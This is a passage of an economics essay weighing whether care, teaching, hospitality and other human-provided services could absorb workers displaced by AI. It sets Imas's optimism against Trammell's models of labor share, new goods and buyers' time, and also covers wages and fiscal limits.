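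Restaurants are slightly more informative. EIG notes that Olive Garden customers can order and pay on a tablet, but a waiter still greets them, offers to take the order and checks on them during the meal. Expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets, and some employ extra staff to pull out chairs or advise on wine. This suggests diners value attention and buy more of it when they can afford to. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of waiters to fall by only 1 percent over a decade.

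Still, waiters keep their jobs partly because tablets cannot carry plates. EIG says self-checkout has failed to replace 3.2 million cashiers, but shoppers may go to a cashier to avoid scanning and bagging their own goods rather than for human contact.

Recorded music is a closer substitute for human work, since a bar can play a recording that is better than the local band. EIG counts more than 200,000 employed musicians and composers in the United States, more than at any time since 1850, and treats this as a reason for optimism. But a commenter on EIG's essay pointed out that the population is more than four and a half times what it was in 1900, while the number of musicians on EIG's chart is only two and a half times what it was. That works out to roughly one musician for every 950 people in 1900 and one for every 1,700 today.

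The share of Americans who make a living as musicians has fallen by almost half over a century in which Americans became several times richer. They still pay to hear musicians play live, but recordings have met most of the growing demand for music at very little cost.

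## Whether these services can employ most workers, and at what wage

In what Imas calls the relational sector, the human provider is part of the value. The sector includes care, education, hospitality, therapy, craft and many local services, as well as music, which could never employ most of the workforce alone. Imas expects the sector to take in displaced workers as people made richer by AI spend much of the gain on it. This income effect would occur even if machines improved equally fast in every sector. If human services were also slower to automate, a price effect would add to it.

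Imas thinks people are slow to tire of such services. A family can eat only so much, but people measure their status against others', so their desire for it may keep growing as they get richer.

### What richer people buy

The main historical evidence comes from Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri's *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2021). They fitted a model of consumer demand to data from 39 countries since the Second World War, then used it to estimate how much of the movement of workers between agriculture, manufacturing and services came from income effects and how much from price effects. Imas cites them as attributing over 75 percent to income effects, a figure from the 2019 revision of a working paper by Comin and colleagues. In the published abstract, they say only that income effects account for "the bulk."

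The percentage depends heavily on the method, and this matters more than its exact value. In a 2020 draft, Comin and colleagues put the overall figure at over 73 percent. For services relative to manufacturing, they found that income effects alone accounted for 84 percent of the change their model predicted within countries, and price effects alone for 27 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because the effects are not independent. The economist Timo Boppart, using American data and a different model of demand, found that the two effects were about equally important.

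These estimates also cover services as a whole, from nursing to insurance, so they cannot show whether people want more human contact as they get richer. The income effect is also weaker in rich countries. According to the 2020 estimates, when total spending rises by 10 percent, spending on services rises by 12.9 percent in Tanzania but only 10.4 percent in the Netherlands. Services already make up most of what rich countries buy, so spending on them cannot grow much faster than total spending.

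Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, comes closer to answering the question by calculating the share of each product's price that goes to workers' pay, counting every stage of production, and matching the results to American household spending. In a 2018 version of the paper, Hubmer found that labor's share of what households bought was 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th.

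Economic growth should therefore raise labor's share of income, other things being equal. According to Hubmer, this effect offset the replacement of workers by machines until the early 1980s. Equipment prices then fell faster, and labor's share dropped by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. At the same real income, households in later decades bought things that took less labor to produce, mainly because producers had found ways to make them with less.

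Imas reasonably takes this to mean that demand can move toward labor-intensive services while labor's share of income falls. But the gap between rich and poor households is modest, and one generation of falling equipment prices outweighed it.

Imas also cites a government survey of household spending in 2022. The top fifth of households by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was higher for eating out, entertainment and education. Some of the money spent in these three categories pays for rent, ingredients and equipment, so the spending figures overstate how much reaches the people providing the services.

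### Fifty million workers, or half a percent of GDP

Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers in relational services, roughly three in ten payroll jobs. The sector would have to grow by about 60 percent to employ even half of today's payroll workforce.

Trammell points out in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and that wages in those industries come to less than 0.6 percent.

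The gap between these figures depends largely on how care and teaching jobs are classified. The relational sector is already huge if nurses and teachers have jobs because people want a human. But if they have jobs because no machine can yet lift a patient or manage a classroom, machines could eventually replace most of Imas's 50 million workers, as tractors replaced farm workers. Employment figures can't show which explanation is right, and neither economist estimates how much of a nurse's pay reflects a preference for people.

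In the comments under the essay, Imas replied to Trammell that machines would take over the routine parts of such jobs and leave the human contact, which would become the main thing people pay for. The jobs could plausibly change in this way, but the number of workers needed would depend on how much contact people want. If contact with patients takes up a third of a nurse's hours and machines take over the rest, hospitals will need as many nurses as before only if patients want three times as much contact.

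These services could employ more people. Cutting class sizes in American schools by a fifth, for example, would take about 920,000 more teachers. But that is only about 0.6 percent of payroll jobs, so employing most workers in these services would require many changes of this size.

### Would scarcity keep labor's share high?

Trammell gives the best case for labor before arguing against it. Suppose that a person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, *K*, and human-intrinsic services, *L*:

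satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

People in this example can get at most one unit of satisfaction from human services, compared with up to 10 from machine-made goods. But the number of people available to provide services is fixed, while the number of machines can keep growing.

In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit would bring. Spending on a good is its price times its quantity. If *L* is 1, labor's share of spending is therefore

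e^(−1) ÷ (e^(−1) + 10*K* × e^(−*K*))

This is 9 percent when *K* is 1, 52 percent when *K* is 5 and 99 percent when *K* is 10. At *K* = 10, people have nearly all the satisfaction machine-made goods can provide, so they will pay almost nothing for more.

Trammell's main objection is that the limit of 10 will rise, because it applies only to today's goods and inventors keep adding new ones. He therefore replaces the first term with *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)), where *N* is a ceiling that rises as new goods appear. The result depends on how quickly *N* rises, as comparing two possible rates with the original formula shows.

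| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Labor share, ceiling fixed at 10 | Labor share, ceiling equal to √*K* | Labor share, ceiling equal to *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 52% | 41% | 17% |
| 10 | 99% | 46% | 9% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1% |

New goods reduce labor's share of income in the long run only if the ceiling rises almost as fast as the supply of machine-made goods. If the ceiling rises only with the square root of that supply, labor still ends up with nearly all income. Trammell expects advanced AI to be very good at inventing uses for itself. If new ideas still became harder to find, he thinks machine owners would put more of their capital into research, and research would gain the share of income that existing goods lost.

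Pay need not fall here when the share does. When the ceiling equals *K*, an hour of human service buys the same quantity of machine-made goods at every level of *K*, and the range of goods keeps growing. Trammell notes that wages rise in the simplest models of an economy where machines can do everything people can, but he takes no position on whether they would rise in practice and thinks they could fall to zero.

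### Songs, sodas and billionaires

Trammell argues that new goods usually draw spending away from labor-intensive services. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually spend all their income on songs, because herders would get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until nobody wanted more, while a song would always take a singer the same time. People now spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

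The other comparison is Coca-Cola. The company can limit the supply of its original drink to the most profitable amount, which human workers as a group cannot do with their labor. Yet the drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, as other companies introduced new sodas.

Neither comparison shows what will happen to care. One soda is a close substitute for another, but someone who wants human company may not accept any machine. Trammell grants that people might always prefer to watch Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen. Spending on singers stayed tiny, but Americans now spend 18 percent of GDP on health care. Imas objects that performers are too narrow a test, and Trammell agreed in the comments that the relational share may have risen a lot if medicine counts as partly relational. But health care grew while machines could not do most of it,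 so its growth doesn't show whether people provide it because patients prefer them or because machines couldn't.

Imas also points to what billionaires buy today, such as handmade clothes, original art and food picked and prepared by hand. Trammell replies that these purchases are weak evidence of what people will buy in a richer future. The spending of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would not have been a good guide to how an American earning $40,000 spends money now. The rich of any period spend more on human services partly because nobody has yet invented the things they would rather have.

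Imas answered that medieval lords had no mass-produced alternatives to human services, while today's rich choose human services despite having many. Present-day spending is therefore more informative than medieval spending, but it still cannot show how people would choose among goods that do not exist. Hubmer's finding that purchases became less labor-intensive at a given income gives some support to Trammell.

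### The buyer's time

Human services also take up the buyer's time. In another of Trammell's examples, people divide their time between a human service and machine-made entertainment. An hour with the human is worth 1. An hour with the machine is worth *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)), where *N* now stands for the quality of what machines provide. Once the machine's hour is worth more than 1, people would refuse the human service even if it were free. Trammell thinks most riders will come to feel this way about human drivers, as they already do about horses.

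This argument gives more reason to worry about wages than the one about new goods, because people cannot earn anything by providing a service that nobody would take for free. It is strong for concerts and restaurants, which compete for people's evenings, but weaker for childcare, which frees up parents' time. A robot nanny would also free up that time, though.

Trammell argues that competition for status need not favor labor. The rich could show off by employing people, but they can also compete by owning things that produce income, such as sports teams and rocket companies, or simply by being the richest. People who compete this way save more, so over time they would hold more of the world's wealth. In principle, two rivals trying to outdo each other in capital could drive labor's share of income to zero.

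That is an extreme outcome. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) argues that labor's share could fall a long way under much weaker assumptions than those needed for it to reach zero. If machines do not replace people perfectly, the share reaches zero only if capital keeps accumulating forever, which requires the return on investment to stay high enough to reward savers however much capital there is. Rapid progress may hinder that accumulation, because it makes older machines obsolete and investors have to recover the loss. For most people, though, the difference between a very small share and none may not matter much. Trammell notes that an economy where labor's share was below 5 percent, or went mostly to a few star performers, would be almost as unequal as one where it was zero.

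### What care work pays now

Care is the largest part of the relational sector, and because the population is aging, it is also the part most likely to keep growing in the near term. Private health care and social assistance employed 23.9 million Americans in June 2026, about 15 percent of payroll jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects these industries to add nearly two million jobs between 2024 and 2034, including about 740,000 for home health and personal care aides.

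Those aides earned a median of $17.21 an hour in May 2025, or about $35,800 a year for full-time work. Rapid growth in jobs has not made them well paid. AI could lower their pay if people who lose office jobs move into care faster than demand for it grows. Licensing and long training give nurses and therapists some protection, but would also keep many displaced workers out of those better-paid jobs.

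There is some evidence that richer customers raise low-skilled workers' pay. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that the industries on which people spend more as they get richer rely heavily on both high-skilled and low-skilled workers. In its model, this demand accounts for 42 percent of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016. For low-skilled workers it accounts for 210 percent, which means that demand alone would have raised their relative pay about twice as much as it actually rose, but other forces held it back. AI could also hold pay down, because Restrepo's cap on wages at the cost of a machine would apply to any care worker whose clients would not pay extra for a person.

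Imas's forecast is for rich countries, where rising incomes could pay for the new services. He is less hopeful about countries that depend on exporting standardized goods. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing economy in which AI raises formal businesses' output and household income. Families then want more local goods and services, and workers move into the informal sector to provide them. Real wages rise sharply if consumers are unwilling to switch to other goods. Even in this favorable case, the new work is informal, which usually means no contract or benefits.

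### Who would pay

Demand for human-performed services has to come from people with money. Vishnoi observes in *Who Pays for What Remains?* that a teacher can pay a musician, who can pay a caregiver, but they cannot support one another indefinitely unless income comes in from outside the group.

For example, suppose machines do everything except human services, and their owners receive 900 a year. If the owners spend a tenth of that on human services, workers receive 90. If workers spend half their own income on each other's services and the rest on machine-made goods, total wages come to 180, because workers spend part of each payment on other workers. If the owners spent nothing on human services, workers would have no wages to spend on each other, so total wages would be zero, and workers could buy machine-made goods only with savings, benefits or income from shares.

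Imas has considered a similar collapse, in which owners already have all they want and displaced workers cannot afford to buy. He thinks the desire for exclusive and personal services makes this collapse less likely, because owners would keep buying from people. But a small number of owners would have limited time to be taught, massaged or entertained. The more concentrated the ownership of machines, the less plausible it is that the owners' spending alone could employ everyone else.

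Redistribution would help by giving money to people who have more unmet needs. In EIG's essay, the economist Adam Ozimek regards redistribution as more a political problem than an economic one, because the growth that caused the inequality would also provide the means to reduce it. For people who still want jobs, he favors a wage subsidy. If a family would pay $15 an hour for a carer and nobody will do the work for less than $20, a subsidy of $5 an hour would create a job. The subsidy works only where some demand for human workers remains, and its cost rises as the gap between those two wages widens.

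Governments already pay for much of the world's care and teaching, so the future of these jobs depends heavily on tax revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. If public services expand as much as people want, the economy grows by 12 percent, but the budget deficit before interest payments still rises by nearly 1 percent of output.

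Cost disease, the rising relative cost of public services, adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit. Almost all of the increase in the deficit occurs because income moves from workers to the owners of capital, who pay tax at a lower rate. If governments instead provide only the services they provide now, the deficit falls by 1.5 points, but publicly funded care and teaching do not expand.

Bastani and colleagues calculate that public services could grow by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, less than the 11.3 percent people would want. These figures are for a fairly small amount of automation, and the model leaves out any rise in unemployment. Governments could close the gap by taxing capital more. Albrecht warns that such taxes hurt workers as long as production still needs their labor, which would be a drawback of funding human services this way until machines had replaced most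 other work.
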